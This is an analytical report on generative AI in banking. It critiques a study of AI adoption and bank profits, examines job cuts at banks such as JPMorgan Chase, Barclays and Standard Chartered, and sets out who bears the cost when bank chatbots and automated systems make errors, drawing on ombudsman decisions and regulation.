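Kikuchi counts a bank as an adopter when certain terms appear in its filings with the American securities regulator. The list includes "ChatGPT" and "large language model", but also "robo-advisor", "algorithmic trading" and "digital transformation". A bank could therefore count as an adopter of generative AI because it described a new mobile app as part of its digital transformation. The comparison group, meanwhile, could include a bank that uses a chatbot every day but doesn't mention it in its filings. The paper's table of definitions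 gives only the narrower terms, so it is unclear which list produced the results. Kikuchi reports similar results after excluding standard risk warnings, but the remaining mentions don't necessarily show that a bank had spent anything on AI.

The sample is also much smaller than it first appears. Kikuchi starts with 809 banks, but only 126 have complete data, and 41 of those are adopters. The headline estimate uses only 10 adopters and 36 comparison banks, and the estimate for large banks uses 4 adopters and 8 others. A 20-point drop at one of the 10 adopters would lower their average by two points, almost half of the reported effect.

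Some of the numbers are inconsistent. Kikuchi also models how banks affect one another, and reports 24,270 observations for all banks, for the large banks alone and for the small banks alone, although each subgroup should have fewer observations than the full sample. The figure equals 809 banks multiplied by 30 quarters, as if every bank had complete data, but the summary statistics give a return on equity for only 13,777 observations.

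That second model also gives the opposite result, in which adoption is associated with a return on equity 0.42 points higher. Kikuchi attributes the contradiction to stronger banks being more likely to adopt AI. However, the model already removes permanent differences between banks, so lasting strength cannot explain it.

Another problem is that adoption in the main estimate starts in the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and set off a crisis among American regional banks. Many banks had to pay more to keep their depositors, which cut their profits. If the ten adopters were more exposed to the crisis than the comparison banks, the method would wrongly attribute part of the resulting fall in profits to AI.

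Kikuchi's quarter-by-quarter results make it even harder to blame AI. If the comparison is sound, the gap between the groups should be close to zero before adoption, but the adopters' return on equity was already 3.1 points lower in the quarter before they first mentioned AI in their filings. It then improved by about 1.9 points. Kikuchi suggests that banks had been spending on preparations before they mentioned AI. A simpler reading is that the adopters were already in trouble for some other reason. In Kikuchi's favour, a test with a false adoption date in 2020 found no significant effect, but that test cannot detect a problem that began in 2022 or 2023.

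The size of the effect is also implausible. The average return on equity in the data is 10.8%, so a fall of 4.28 points would cut an average bank's profit by about 40%. For large banks, Kikuchi estimates a smaller fall in profit, 0.159% of assets, but at a bank with JPMorganChase's $4.4 trillion of assets that would still be about $7 billion a year, more than three times what Dimon said the bank spends on AI.

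Kikuchi's results therefore do not show that AI lowers banks' profits, and for the same reasons they do not support the J-curve. A better study would measure operating costs, which AI affects directly, instead of return on equity, which also depends on loan losses and interest rates. It would also need the dates when banks actually began using the tools.

### What would refute the J-curve

Kikuchi expected large banks to suffer more because they have more old systems to connect. The estimates showed the opposite, which Kikuchi then attributed to economies of scale. The J-curve theory makes this kind of reinterpretation easy, because no result can count against it if poor results are treated as investment and good results as the payoff.

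The theory's supporters need to say when the gains should appear so that it can be tested. If it is right, banks that put language models into wide use in 2023 should see their costs fall, relative to similar banks, before banks that started in 2025 do. If the early group still has higher costs than similar banks five years after starting, and the later group is following the same path, the theory, or at least the version that promises gains within a few years, will have failed for banks.

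The early costs also have to be temporary. In the $300 million example, the bank profits because AI costs $30 million a year to run and saves $80 million. If it cost $80 million a year to run, the bank would never recover its investment. Many suppliers charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so the bill grows as employees use AI more. According to Maricic, the cost of AI came up on 53% of financial firms' calls in the latest results season, compared with 3% in late 2022. Prices per unit of text may fall, but banks may also use the models much more.

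Even if AI makes banks more productive, their cost-income ratios may not improve. If every bank can process an account at half the cost, competition may force them all to charge less, and customers will get most of the benefit. A test of AI's effect on productivity should therefore measure the cost of a unit of work, such as running one current account for a year, including spending on AI. A central bank is well placed to run this test. The Bank of England, for example, already surveys firms about their use of AI and receives detailed financial returns from the banks it supervises. It could ask each bank when it introduced its main AI tools, then compare costs per account at early and late adopters of similar size.

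## What happens to jobs

TAB Insights, a banking research firm, counted 4.35 million employees at 25 of the world's largest banks in 2025, 3.2% more than in 2021, despite the time the largest banks say AI saves. Several banks have since announced thousands of job cuts and linked them to AI. It is hard to tell how many of those jobs AI has replaced, and some of its largest effects may be on people whom banks would otherwise have hired.

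### Five uses for the same gain

If AI makes a department of 1,000 people 10% more productive, the same work takes about 909 people (1,000 ÷ 1.1). The bank could then manage with about 91 fewer people, but the effect on jobs depends on how it responds.

| What the bank does | Jobs left in the department | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses 91 people | 909 | The people it dismisses |
| Stops replacing leavers until 91 have gone | 909 | Applicants it would have hired |
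| Moves 91 people to other departments | 909 | Staff who must retrain, and outside applicants for those posts |
| Takes on 10% more work | 1,000 | Nobody in the department |
| Moves half of the remaining work abroad | About 455 at home | Staff in the home country |

If 8% of the department's staff leave each year anyway, the bank can cut the 91 jobs in a little over a year without dismissing anyone, and it would probably not announce the cuts.

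Growth can save the jobs only if it brings more work. A bank that opens business accounts in three days instead of ten may attract more businesses. But customers will not dispute more payments just because the bank settles disputes faster.

AI can make it easier to move work to a cheaper country. Because assistants help beginners most, a bank could train a new team abroad more quickly. But if a voice bot deals with a simple call for 35 cents, the bank has less reason to send that call overseas.

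### JPMorgan Chase: the same total, different jobs

JPMorgan Chase's headcount rose by only 0.4% during 2025, from 317,233 to 318,512, according to the bank's financial highlights, but the mix of jobs changed. The bank's investor slides show that headcount fell by 4% in operations and 2% in support functions. It rose by 1% in technology and 4% in "revenue-producing & front office support" roles, which include bankers and advisers.

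Jeremy Barnum, the chief financial officer, did not credit AI with this shift. According to JPMorganChase's transcript, he told investors that the bank had discouraged managers from treating hiring as the automatic answer to every problem, but that this was not "a crude hiring freeze". For 2026 the bank planned a more flexible approach, with extra technology staff and more than 160 new branches. At the end of June it had 320,560 employees, 1% more than a year earlier.

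JPMorgan Chase's headcount grew by 2.4% in 2024 and more slowly in 2025. If it had grown at the 2024 rate again, the bank would have ended 2025 with about 6,200 more employees. Nobody lost these jobs, because the bank never created them. The 6,200 figure is not an estimate of AI's effect, since Barnum's hiring discipline could explain the whole difference.

Some departments have changed much more. Jamie Dimon told analysts in July 2026 that AI had cut jobs by 30% to 40% in some parts of the bank, according to The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs*. The bank's total workforce can still grow if these units are small. A team of 500 that shrinks by 40% loses 200 jobs, or 0.06% of the bank's total. People Matters' *AI has cut staffing by up to 40% in parts of JPMorgan* reported Dimon as saying that the bank had offered most of the affected workers other jobs.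 It also reported that hiring was moving towards AI specialists and data scientists. Few people from an operations team could move into those roles without long retraining.

### Cuts and plans at other banks

The 25 banks that TAB Insights examined employed 4.33 million people in 2011 and 4.35 million in 2025. Over that period, customers moved online and banks closed branches. The 2025 total was down from 4.36 million in 2024, the first fall since 2021, but a drop of about 0.2% is too small to count as a trend.

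Individual banks differ widely. HSBC's workforce fell by 28%, from 288,316 employees in 2011 to 208,720 in 2025, and most of that period came before language models were in wide use. Its revenue per employee rose by a third, which implies that total revenue fell by about 4%. A bank's revenue per employee can therefore rise without the bank doing more business.

The table compares recent cuts and plans with what managers have said about AI's part in them.

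| Bank | Jobs | Timing | AI's part, according to management |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 1,633 fewer | 2025 | Much of the fall came from merging acquired businesses |
| Axis Bank | 3,000 | 2025 | No statement quoted |
| Barclays | About 5,000 | 2026 | One cause among several |
| Standard Chartered | About 8,000 | Over five years | Replaces some "lower-value human capital" |

DBS is among the heaviest users of AI in banking. Its headcount fell 4% in 2025, to 39,721, but much of the drop came from those mergers. The bank is retraining engineers, call-centre staff and operations teams to work with AI agents, according to TAB Insights, and plans to open 18 wealth centres in Asia by the end of 2027.

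An outside analyst linked the loss of 3,000 jobs at Axis Bank to AI. The Retail Banker International article mentions that the bank's AI assistant handled more than 10 million chats, and treats this as a sign that the bank relies less on staff. It does not quote anyone at Axis on why the jobs went, or explain how many people the bank dismissed and how many left and were not replaced.

The same article reports that listed Vietnamese banks cut more than 3,000 jobs in the first quarter of the 2026 financial year. Sacombank alone accounted for nearly 85% of these, so the figure reflects one bank's restructuring more than a change across Vietnamese banking. In Germany, Commerzbank plans to cut 3,000 jobs. The analyst attributes this partly to AI, and the bank expects its AI and digital programmes to add €500 million of value a year from 2030.

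Standard Chartered's plan caused the most anger. It covers back-office and support roles, about 12% of the workforce by TAB Insights' estimate. Bill Winters, the chief executive, argued that the plan was not about cutting costs, and used the phrase in the table to describe what AI would replace. *From mild to wild* (Norman, 2026) reports that he later apologised for upsetting colleagues. The head of another large bank told Norman and other journalists the same day that AI was having no material effect on jobs.

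Managers have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role in job cuts. A chief executive who blames AI appears to be modernising the bank, which sounds better to investors than having hired too many people. But giving the same explanation to employees, unions or politicians risks the reaction that Winters got.

### What caused the cuts at Barclays

Barclays' managers gave several explanations for the job cuts the bank announced in October 2026. It said it would cut about 5,000 jobs, or 5% of its workforce, including 1,000 that had already gone in the first half of the year. It expects the programme to save more than £1.1 billion in 2027, before deducting the programme's own cost.

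Barclays' finance director, Anna Cross, said about 60% of the restructuring related to support functions, "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive", according to *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026). Cross named developers as only one example, but *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reported her remark as if support functions meant developers. The bank's description of AI as "icing on the cake" suggests that most of the savings would have come without it.

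Cross also said that calls to the bank had fallen by 10% over the past year, which she credited to better technology for customers. That technology may include AI, but a clearer app or an easier way to reset a password would also reduce calls. Staff per branch also fell by about 10%, after the bank changed how it staffed its branches.

The savings are also too large to come from the 5,000 jobs alone. They work out at £220,000 per job, well above what most support staff cost to employ. The rest presumably comes from buildings, suppliers and old computer systems.

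A change in British employment law may explain why the cuts are coming now. Unfairly dismissed bank employees can currently claim at most about £124,000, but the cap disappears in January 2027. Butcher reports in *Banks in London are planning rolling job cuts between now and Christmas* that six lawyers told Reuters financial firms had sharply increased their job cuts before Christmas. Barclays still has about 4,000 of its cuts to make in that period. Butcher adds that some employers are moving jobs to countries where dismissing people is easier.

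The deadline will affect the employment figures, though it does not explain why Barclays needs fewer people. If banks bring forward cuts they would have made in 2027, British bank employment will fall unusually fast at the end of 2026 and unusually slowly afterwards. Comparing the last quarter of 2026 with the year before would then overstate how fast AI is replacing staff.

Even so, Norman (2026), in *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking’s AI job squeeze*, presents the cuts at both banks as the beginning of AI's effect on banking jobs. NatWest's published savings give reason to doubt this, since the hours it credits to AI in retail banking equal the work of only about 40 people.

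### Testing whether AI replaced the work

Job-cut statistics cannot settle the matter, because they record the reasons employers give. Cameron reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found AI featured in 21% of American job-cut announcements in 2026 up to September, more than any other reason. That figure can include an employer that mentions AI alongside a weak market and a reorganisation, but it omits a bank that leaves 500 vacancies unfilled because of AI without announcing it.

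A better method is to trace where the work went. Suppose a bank introduces an AI assistant and a year later cuts 100 of its 1,000 call handlers. Calls have fallen by 6% because the bank's app now lists transactions under shop names that customers recognise, which accounts for 60 of the jobs. The bank has also moved the work of 20 handlers to a supplier abroad. AI can then explain at most 20 of the 100 cuts, and perhaps none, because the remaining 900 handlers may be working more overtime or customers may be waiting longer for an answer.

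Anyone investigating a real cut would need the same information: how much work there was before and after, what the bank paid suppliers and contractors, and what happened to overtime, waiting times and errors. They would also need to know which tasks had gone. If the cause was an AI system that reads documents, the jobs of people who type in data from them should go first. A 5% cut in every department looks more like the result of a budget target.

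The timing of job cuts can help rule out that AI had already replaced the staff. If a bank dismissed staff in March and its new system went live in September, the system could not have replaced them by the time they left, although the bank may have expected it to do so later. Commonwealth Bank's reversal of its job cuts shows the danger of cutting staff before checking that the work has gone.

The strongest test would compare teams that received a tool early with similar teams that received it later. If the early teams shrank faster while both groups had the same volume of work, AI would be the most likely cause. Banks have the records to make this comparison, but none of the plans described here included one.

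### Forecasts of 400,000 lost jobs and more

TAB Insights calculates that the world's largest banks could lose between 400,000 and 520,000 jobs by 2030. Standard Chartered plans to cut about 12% of its workforce, and HSBC is reportedly considering a cut of about 10%, or 20,000 jobs, over three to five years. TAB Insights reached its estimate by applying similar percentages to the other banks.

Two banks are a weak basis for forecasting the whole industry, and these two are unusual. They attracted attention because they were planning large cuts, while JPMorgan Chase, for example, is still growing. HSBC had also shrunk more than any other bank in the sample since 2011, by an average of 2.3% a year. A 10% cut over five years would be 2.1% a year, slightly slower than its pace before and during the arrival of language models, so even the full cut may only continue that trend.

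Morgan Stanley is more pessimistic. Under a heading that puts up to 20% of the sector's jobs at risk, Norman reports that the bank recently doubled its estimate of the jobs AI will eliminate. A revision that large is evidence that the estimate's assumptions are uncertain.

The evidence so far supports lower estimates of job losses. To lose 400,000 to 520,000 jobs in five years, the 25 banks would have to reduce headcount by about 2% to 2.5% a year, but in 2025 it fell by only 0.2%. According to Mawson, McKinsey also found that AI had caused fewer job losses worldwide than expected.

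But that record mostly covers a period when AI tools could suggest text or code but not carry out a long task alone. Headcounts also change slowly, since a bank has to test a system, change the work around it and wait for people to leave. The forecasts could still prove right, in which case operations and support jobs should begin to fall much faster than 4% and 2% a year at banks like JPMorgan Chase, and total headcount should fall even in years when business is growing.

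### What unions want, and how managers answer

Bank unions object less to the technology than to how employers use it. Australia's Finance Sector Union, which fought the cuts at Commonwealth Bank, argues that banks present ordinary cost-cutting as innovation. It says the work often remains and falls to colleagues or cheaper staff overseas. In the title of its statement on the bank's 300 job cuts in early 2026, the union set the cuts beside a profit of A$5 billion to make the point that the employees who helped earn the money did not share in it.

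Workloads rise when a bank cuts a larger share of its staff than the share of work AI takes over. If AI takes over 4% of a department's work and the bank cuts 10% of the staff, the remaining 90% have 96% of the work to do, almost 7% more each than before. The bank's figures would show higher productivity, but some of the gain would come from people skipping breaks.

A bank could share the gain with staff by raising pay, guaranteeing jobs for a period or shortening the working week. Dimon told analysts that competition would prevent any single bank from keeping the savings, The Next Web reports. If so, managers might resist paying them out to staff because the bank might then struggle to match its rivals' prices. That argument is reasonable in the long run, but it applies equally to dividends, and a bank that gets ahead of its competitors may keep the extra profit for several years.

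Workers outside call centres are uneasy too. PYMNTS's *Bank Workers Feel Unmoored as CEOs Talk AI-Related Cuts* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, mentions an investment banker who had used an AI tool to prepare for a client meeting and joked that he might not be needed in five to ten years. David Parsons, an employment lawyer, said the middle office, which includes risk and compliance staff, was vulnerable. He also warned that banks could face discrimination claims if their cuts fell mainly on female administrative staff or on large numbers of junior workers, and called this "an underpriced risk".

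Managers usually answer that they will rely on voluntary departures, retraining and growth. In *Future-Ready by Design* (2026), JPMorgan Chase promises employees training in AI and describes analysts and interns who rose to lead large businesses. The bank's revenue-producing and front-office roles are also growing, so it has places to move people.

Retraining works only if the new jobs suit the people who need them. An offer counts as redeployment in the bank's figures even if the job is 200 miles away or pays less. A payments clerk may not want to become a financial adviser, a job that involves selling and, in many countries, passing exams. Parsons said it was unclear how retraining would work in practice. Banks could answer him by publishing how many people accepted the jobs they were offered, what those jobs paid, and how many people were still in them a year later.

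Voluntary departures are gentler on existing staff but an awkward way to reshape a bank. People leave departments that still need them, and the most employable often go first. Relying on departures also harms would-be recruits, who have no union to represent them.

### Young people in exposed jobs

Those people are mostly young, and economists have begun to study their employment in national data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that in the United States employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is "exposed" if AI could do or assist with many of its tasks, whether or not the employer uses AI. The researchers did not find widespread job losses across the workforce.

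The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in hiring. Since late 2022, French employers have reduced permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, with no discernible fall in the total number of employees. This is consistent with employers using AI to avoid replacing workers who leave.

In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people had fallen there too, including in jobs with little exposure to AI. If, for example, it fell by 12% in exposed jobs and 10% in the rest, AI could explain roughly two percentage points of the fall in exposed jobs, and something else, such as a weak economy, would explain the other ten.

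The three results may all be right for their own countries, since employers differ in how fast they adopt AI and how easily they can dismiss people. Exposed jobs also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Many are office jobs in technology and finance, where employers hired heavily after the pandemic and may have cut back when interest rates rose. A gap that opened in late 2022 is as consistent with that explanation as with the release of ChatGPT.

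None of the three studies is about banks, but there are reasons to expect a stronger effect there. Junior bank staff spend much of their time on tasks like checking identity documents and drafting credit memos, which language models do well. Senior jobs are better protected because regulators expect a named person to take responsibility for important decisions. TAB Insights reports that banks have slowed hiring of junior analysts and of staff in administration, operations and credit processing. *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) also reports that banks are freezing hiring in some areas as they introduce more AI. PYMNTS quotes a student at Warwick University who was considering a master's degree to give himself another year to apply for jobs.

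The evidence from call centres gives some reason for optimism, since AI assistants raised the productivity of beginners most. This makes beginners better value for money, so banks might hire more of them. That advantage disappears if AI can do the whole task without them. The outlook for junior staff therefore depends on how often banks use AI to help people rather than replace them.

### Where the next reviewers come from

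A bank that hires fewer junior staff saves money immediately but may run short of experienced staff years later. Investigators learn to notice when an AI system has mistaken a coincidence for an explanation by writing up hundreds of cases themselves. Engineers likewise learn to review an AI agent's code by writing code themselves. TAB Insights considers the loss of this on-the-job training the most underestimated long-term risk to the industry.

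Suppose a bank needs 300 experienced reviewers and 10% of them leave each year, so it has to replace 30. It hires 100 juniors a year, and 30 of them stay for the five years it takes to become a reviewer. Then AI takes over much of the junior work, and the bank cuts its intake to 50 a year.

For five years the bank has no shortage, because the people it hired before the change are still qualifying. After that, only 15 new reviewers qualify each year while 10% of the existing ones leave. Ten years after the change, the bank has about 239 reviewers, a fifth fewer than it needs, and the executives who halved the intake have probably left their posts. The number of reviewers continues to fall towards 150.

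The bank could try to hire reviewers from competitors, but that fails if the competitors have made the same cuts. Relying on such hiring also gives each bank a reason to let others pay for the training. Better AI may solve the problem by reducing the need for human reviewers, and a bank that expects this could reasonably train fewer. That would be a risk, however, because the bank has to decide on its intake five years before it finds out whether it was right.

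TAB Insights recommends smaller groups of recruits with more structured training. In the example, 50 juniors a year would be enough if the share who stay and qualify rose from 30% to 60%. The bank would have to pay them to do some work that AI could do faster. It could have trainees investigate a random tenth of alerts without AI and then compare their conclusions with the AI's. The bank would also learn from those comparisons how often the AI is wrong.

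## Who pays for mistakes: customers, staff, banks and suppliers

Banks are usually liable for what their AI systems tell customers and do to customers' accounts. But the customer normally loses the money or time first, and is compensated only if she notices the mistake, complains and can show what happened.

### A chatbot gives the wrong deadline

Suppose a British customer pays £60 by debit card for shoes that never arrive, and her bank's chatbot tells her she has 13 months to dispute the payment. That is the legal limit for reporting a payment she did not authorise, but for missing goods Visa and Mastercard generally allow about 120 days. When she comes back in the seventh month, the bank can no longer send a chargeback. The contact centre has counted the chat as a success because it was handled without a human agent.

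The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns an airline rather than a bank. It comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind courts elsewhere. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on the airline chatbot's answer that passengers could apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, even after travelling. The answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

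Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. It saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The customer, Moffatt, received C$650.88, the difference between the fares paid and the reduced fares, plus interest and fees.

British bank customers can take such disputes to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and it can order a bank to pay. It tends to compensate customers for the consequences of a false statement without making the bank honour it. In *DRN-5822438*, for example, a decision from early 2026, Santander told a customer in an online chat that he had overpaid his credit card. (The decision refers to an "agent" without specifying whether this was a person or a bot.) He moved £1,330.93 to his bank account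 and spent it.

The customer had to repay the money. He had benefited from it, and the ombudsman expected him to have checked a surplus he had not known about. Santander reversed the charges for exceeding his credit limit and paid him £400, which the ombudsman considered fair. The ombudsman took a stricter view of double-checking than the Canadian tribunal did, although an unexpected £1,330 is a better reason for suspicion than a plausible refund rule.

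In *DRN-5937757*, a customer wanted £510 in old direct debits back, and Barclays staff repeatedly promised her a refund within three working days. The ombudsman awarded her £250 for distress and inconvenience but not the refund, because Barclays was entitled to ask for more evidence.

The same reasoning would apply to the customer with the missing shoes. If she would have won a dispute filed on time, the false deadline cost her £60 and the bank should repay it. If the shop could have proved delivery, she lost no money by waiting, and the bank would owe her at most a little for the inconvenience.

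A customer also needs to prove what the chatbot told her, as Moffatt could with a screenshot. In *DRN-5841033*, another Santander customer complained about the bank's chatbot and automated phone menu, and the bank had no record of either conversation. Santander keeps chats only if the customer has logged in first, and records calls only once the menu transfers them to a person. The ombudsman accepted the customer's account but rejected his complaint, partly because he had hung up after about three and a half minutes. A missing transcript would do more harm to a customer whose whole case depends on one sentence from the chatbot.

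A chatbot can also fail to pass on a complaint. In *DRN-4835349*, a disabled NatWest customer asked the bank's chatbot about a QR code, then tried to complain, then asked for a human. The chatbot responded only to specific wording and did not log the complaint. Three days later he reached a person within minutes by choosing "account opening query" from a list. The ombudsman ruled in 2024 that NatWest had to provide effective support through every channel, and raised the customer's compensation from £160 to £300.

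### An automated check freezes an account

Suppose the bank's software blocks the café's account, with £9,000 in it, after the festival weekend, and an employee lifts the block ten days later. The owners find out when a payment to a supplier fails. The missed delivery costs them £1,500 in profit, and they spend hours on the phone to staff who may not be allowed to explain the block.

Whether they can recover the £1,500 depends on why the bank held the money. British law protects a bank that delays a payment because its staff genuinely suspect money laundering, even if they turn out to be wrong. The bank's position is probably weaker if software blocked the account and nobody reviewed the block for ten days, because a high score from software is not a suspicion held by a person.

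If the bank was at fault, an ombudsman may award interest. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman, which covers Jersey and Guernsey, normally uses a simple rate of 8% a year when a bank's actions deny a customer access to money and the exact loss is hard to establish. In one case, a NatWest customer could not access £60,000 for six months. Interest at that rate came to £2,400, but the ombudsman thought the full amount would be unfair because the bank was not entirely to blame for the delay. For the café, interest on £9,000 for ten days would be about £20, and it would have to prove the lost £1,500 separately.

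The block could improve the bank's figures. If the bank counts every payment it stops as fraud prevented, and doesn't correct the total when it clears a customer, it counts the café's own money as a gain from AI. The time staff spend on the owners' complaint goes into another department's costs.

### An assistant puts a false statement in a complaint file

Suppose a fraudster takes £3,000 from a customer's account. The customer tells the call handler, "I never gave anyone the code", but the AI-written note records that she did. A complaint handler relies on the note and refuses to refund her. A British bank can refuse to refund an unauthorised payment if the customer was grossly negligent, and sharing a security code may count. The bank has to prove the negligence, but it now has the false note as evidence.

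Perhaps nobody will notice the error. The rejection letter may mention only that she failed to protect her security details. British and EU data protection law lets her request the note and the call recording and have errors corrected, but she has to suspect an error first, and until then she bears the £3,000 loss.

If she goes to the ombudsman and wins, the bank must refund her. But the ombudsman may be unable to examine how the bank handled her complaint, because complaint handling is not itself a regulated activity (*DRN-5588875*). The ombudsman also does not punish banks or decide whether they should change their procedures, which *DRN-5671811* describes as the job of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). A decision in her favour therefore corrects only her case, and the same kind of error may remain in hundreds of others.

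Banks already lose many fraud disputes that reach the ombudsman, with or without AI. *Bank wrongly rejects fraud refunds for more than 1,000 customers* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the ombudsman ruled against Monzo in 34% of 3,372 cases over a year and against NatWest in 33% of 1,972. Those figures leave out customers who accepted a wrong rejection.

In this example, the bank's productivity figure includes the two minutes that AI saved on the note. The £3,000 refund appears months later, under fraud losses or compensation. JPMorganChase, Bank of America and NatWest have not said whether they subtract such costs from the savings they attribute to AI.

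### What the law requires in late 2026

A bank has much the same duties whether a person or a bot deals with the customer. The table gives the main rules for payments from a personal bank account. Some rules are different for credit cards.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an unauthorised payment | 60 days from the statement, for full protection | Up to 13 months, without undue delay | Up to 13 months, without undue delay |
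| What the bank must do | Investigate within 10 business days, or refund provisionally and usually take up to 45 days | Refund by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud | Refund by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud |
| Time to answer a complaint about a payment | No general federal deadline | 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional cases | 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional cases |
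| Human review of automated decisions | No general federal right | Yes, for significant decisions made by software alone | Yes, for significant decisions made by software alone |

An American bank can require customers to report payment errors to a particular phone number or address, but it then needs reasonable procedures for directing them there. A chatbot that answers "I didn't make this payment" without directing the customer to that number or address would not meet that standard.

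In *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator for consumer finance, estimated that 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. It warned that a bot might not recognise when a customer was invoking a federal right, and that banks could be liable if a bot broke consumer law. In a blog post, the CFPB added that it intended to use "all the available tools" to prevent harm.

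The CFPB now labels its announcement of the report as archived content that may be outdated. The label did not repeal any rule, because the report, according to its own footnote, imposed no obligations and interpreted no law. Customers keep their statutory rights, but they can no longer assume that the bureau will monitor chatbots as it promised in 2023.

British banks have a broader obligation under the Consumer Duty, which came into force in July 2023 for products on sale. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers (FCA, *Consumer Duty implementation*, 2024). A bank whose chatbot gives no false answers could still breach the Duty if the chatbot leaves customers with no route to the help they need. Customers cannot sue a bank for breaching the Duty, but the FCA can enforce it and the ombudsman can take it into account.

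The FCA has chosen not to write special rules for AI. Its Mills Review of AI in retail finance left the Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers' responsibility unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services*. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), expects closer supervision and advises financial firms to compare each use of AI with the examples. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, objected in Investment Week that the FCA had done little to clarify what it expects.

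The right to human review belongs only to individuals, so the café, which is a company, could not use it, though someone with a frozen personal account might. It also applies only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore cannot safely avoid the rule by having an employee approve every score without reading the file. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave firms more freedom to automate decisions, but kept the customer's right to contest them and have a person step in.

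Newer EU rules, which member states had to apply from June 2026, also let someone buying a financial product through a chatbot ask for a human before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. Since 20 November 2026, another new EU law has given loan applicants a right to human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit but need not offer a human review.

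Some American banks are making customers responsible for their own AI agents. Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November 2026 hold customers responsible for what these agents do in their accounts, including mistakes, according to Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*. JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America have given similar warnings, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

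It is uncertain how far such terms protect the banks. American payment law generally treats a transfer as authorised if the customer gave her login to the person who made it and had not yet told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. Congress passed that law in 1978, and it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a "person". A contract also cannot take away the customer's rights under the law.

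### What the AI supplier owes the bank

The customer normally has no contract with the AI supplier, so she claims from the bank. The bank can then try to recover the money from the supplier, and its chances depend mostly on three parts of their contract.

A liability cap limits the total the supplier must pay, often to the previous 12 months' fees. Suppose a bank pays £2 million a year for a chatbot, and a faulty update gives 200,000 customers a false deadline that costs each of them £60. The bank refunds £12 million. Under such a cap, even if the supplier accepts all the blame, the bank recovers £2 million and bears the other £10 million.

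Suppliers commonly exclude liability for lost profits and indirect losses, and many warn that a model's output may be wrong and that the client must check it. The supplier has also done nothing wrong if the bank caused the error, for example if the model accurately repeated an outdated deadline from the bank's policy library.

An indemnity is a promise to cover particular claims from third parties. AI suppliers often offer one for copyright claims over what a model produces, but that does not cover a bank whose chatbot misquoted a fee. The bank can also promise to cover the supplier if the bank misuses the system.

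Large banks can negotiate better terms, such as a higher cap on liability for data breaches. 2023 guidance from American bank regulators advises banks to consider whether a supplier's liability limit is in proportion to the loss the supplier could cause. English courts can reject some unreasonable limits in standard terms, but they are reluctant to overturn limits that large companies negotiated with legal advice.

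Regulators generally do not let a bank pass its duties on to a supplier. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) summarises the FCA's view that a bank's senior managers remain accountable for systems the bank has outsourced. TheCityUK, which represents the British financial industry, reports that its members want clarity on how the rules apply when unregulated technology companies are involved.

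New EU product liability rules will do little to help bank customers. The rules treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they cover only injury, damaged property and lost data. A customer who has just lost money because of a false answer from software has to rely on other law.

### The employee who approved it

When a bank investigates an error, it often finds an employee's name on the approval. Suppose that employee has a target of reviewing 60 AI-drafted complaint replies in a seven-hour day, which allows seven minutes for each. Reading the file and listening to the relevant part of the call takes 20 minutes, so she could properly check only 21 replies a day.

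If 5% of the drafts contain a serious error, she sees three of these a day. If she skims, she catches one and sends two out under her name, or about 440 in a working year of 220 days. If she checks every draft properly, she misses her target by almost two-thirds. The bank has a reason to criticise her in both cases, for the errors or for the missed target.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a worker in this position a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs a collision, the worker takes the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled. Hindsight makes this worse, because an investigator who spends an hour on a file already known to be wrong will find the mistake obvious, although the reviewer had seven minutes and no reason to single out that file.

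Staff can face more than a reprimand for mistakes. The FCA's conduct rules require most employees of British banks to work with due skill, care and diligence, and banks must tell the regulator when they take certain disciplinary measures over a breach. Senior managers are accountable for the system as a whole, but it is harder to show that an executive set an unrealistic target than that a reviewer approved a particular letter.

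There is still a good argument for holding reviewers responsible. If nothing happens when they approve a false statement, some will stop reading the drafts. But responsibility improves their work only if they have enough time, can see the original evidence and can reject a draft without being penalised for the delay. A bank could test this by adding drafts with known errors to the queue. If nearly all reviewers miss the same error, the cause is probably the target they have to meet or the screen they use, and disciplining one of them will not fix it.

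### When nobody complains

Some bankers and lawyers argue that banks are liable for AI errors, so they bear the risk and have every reason to prevent them. This argument is most convincing for large unauthorised payments, which customers usually notice and banks must refund quickly, and much weaker for small losses that customers do not recognise as mistakes.

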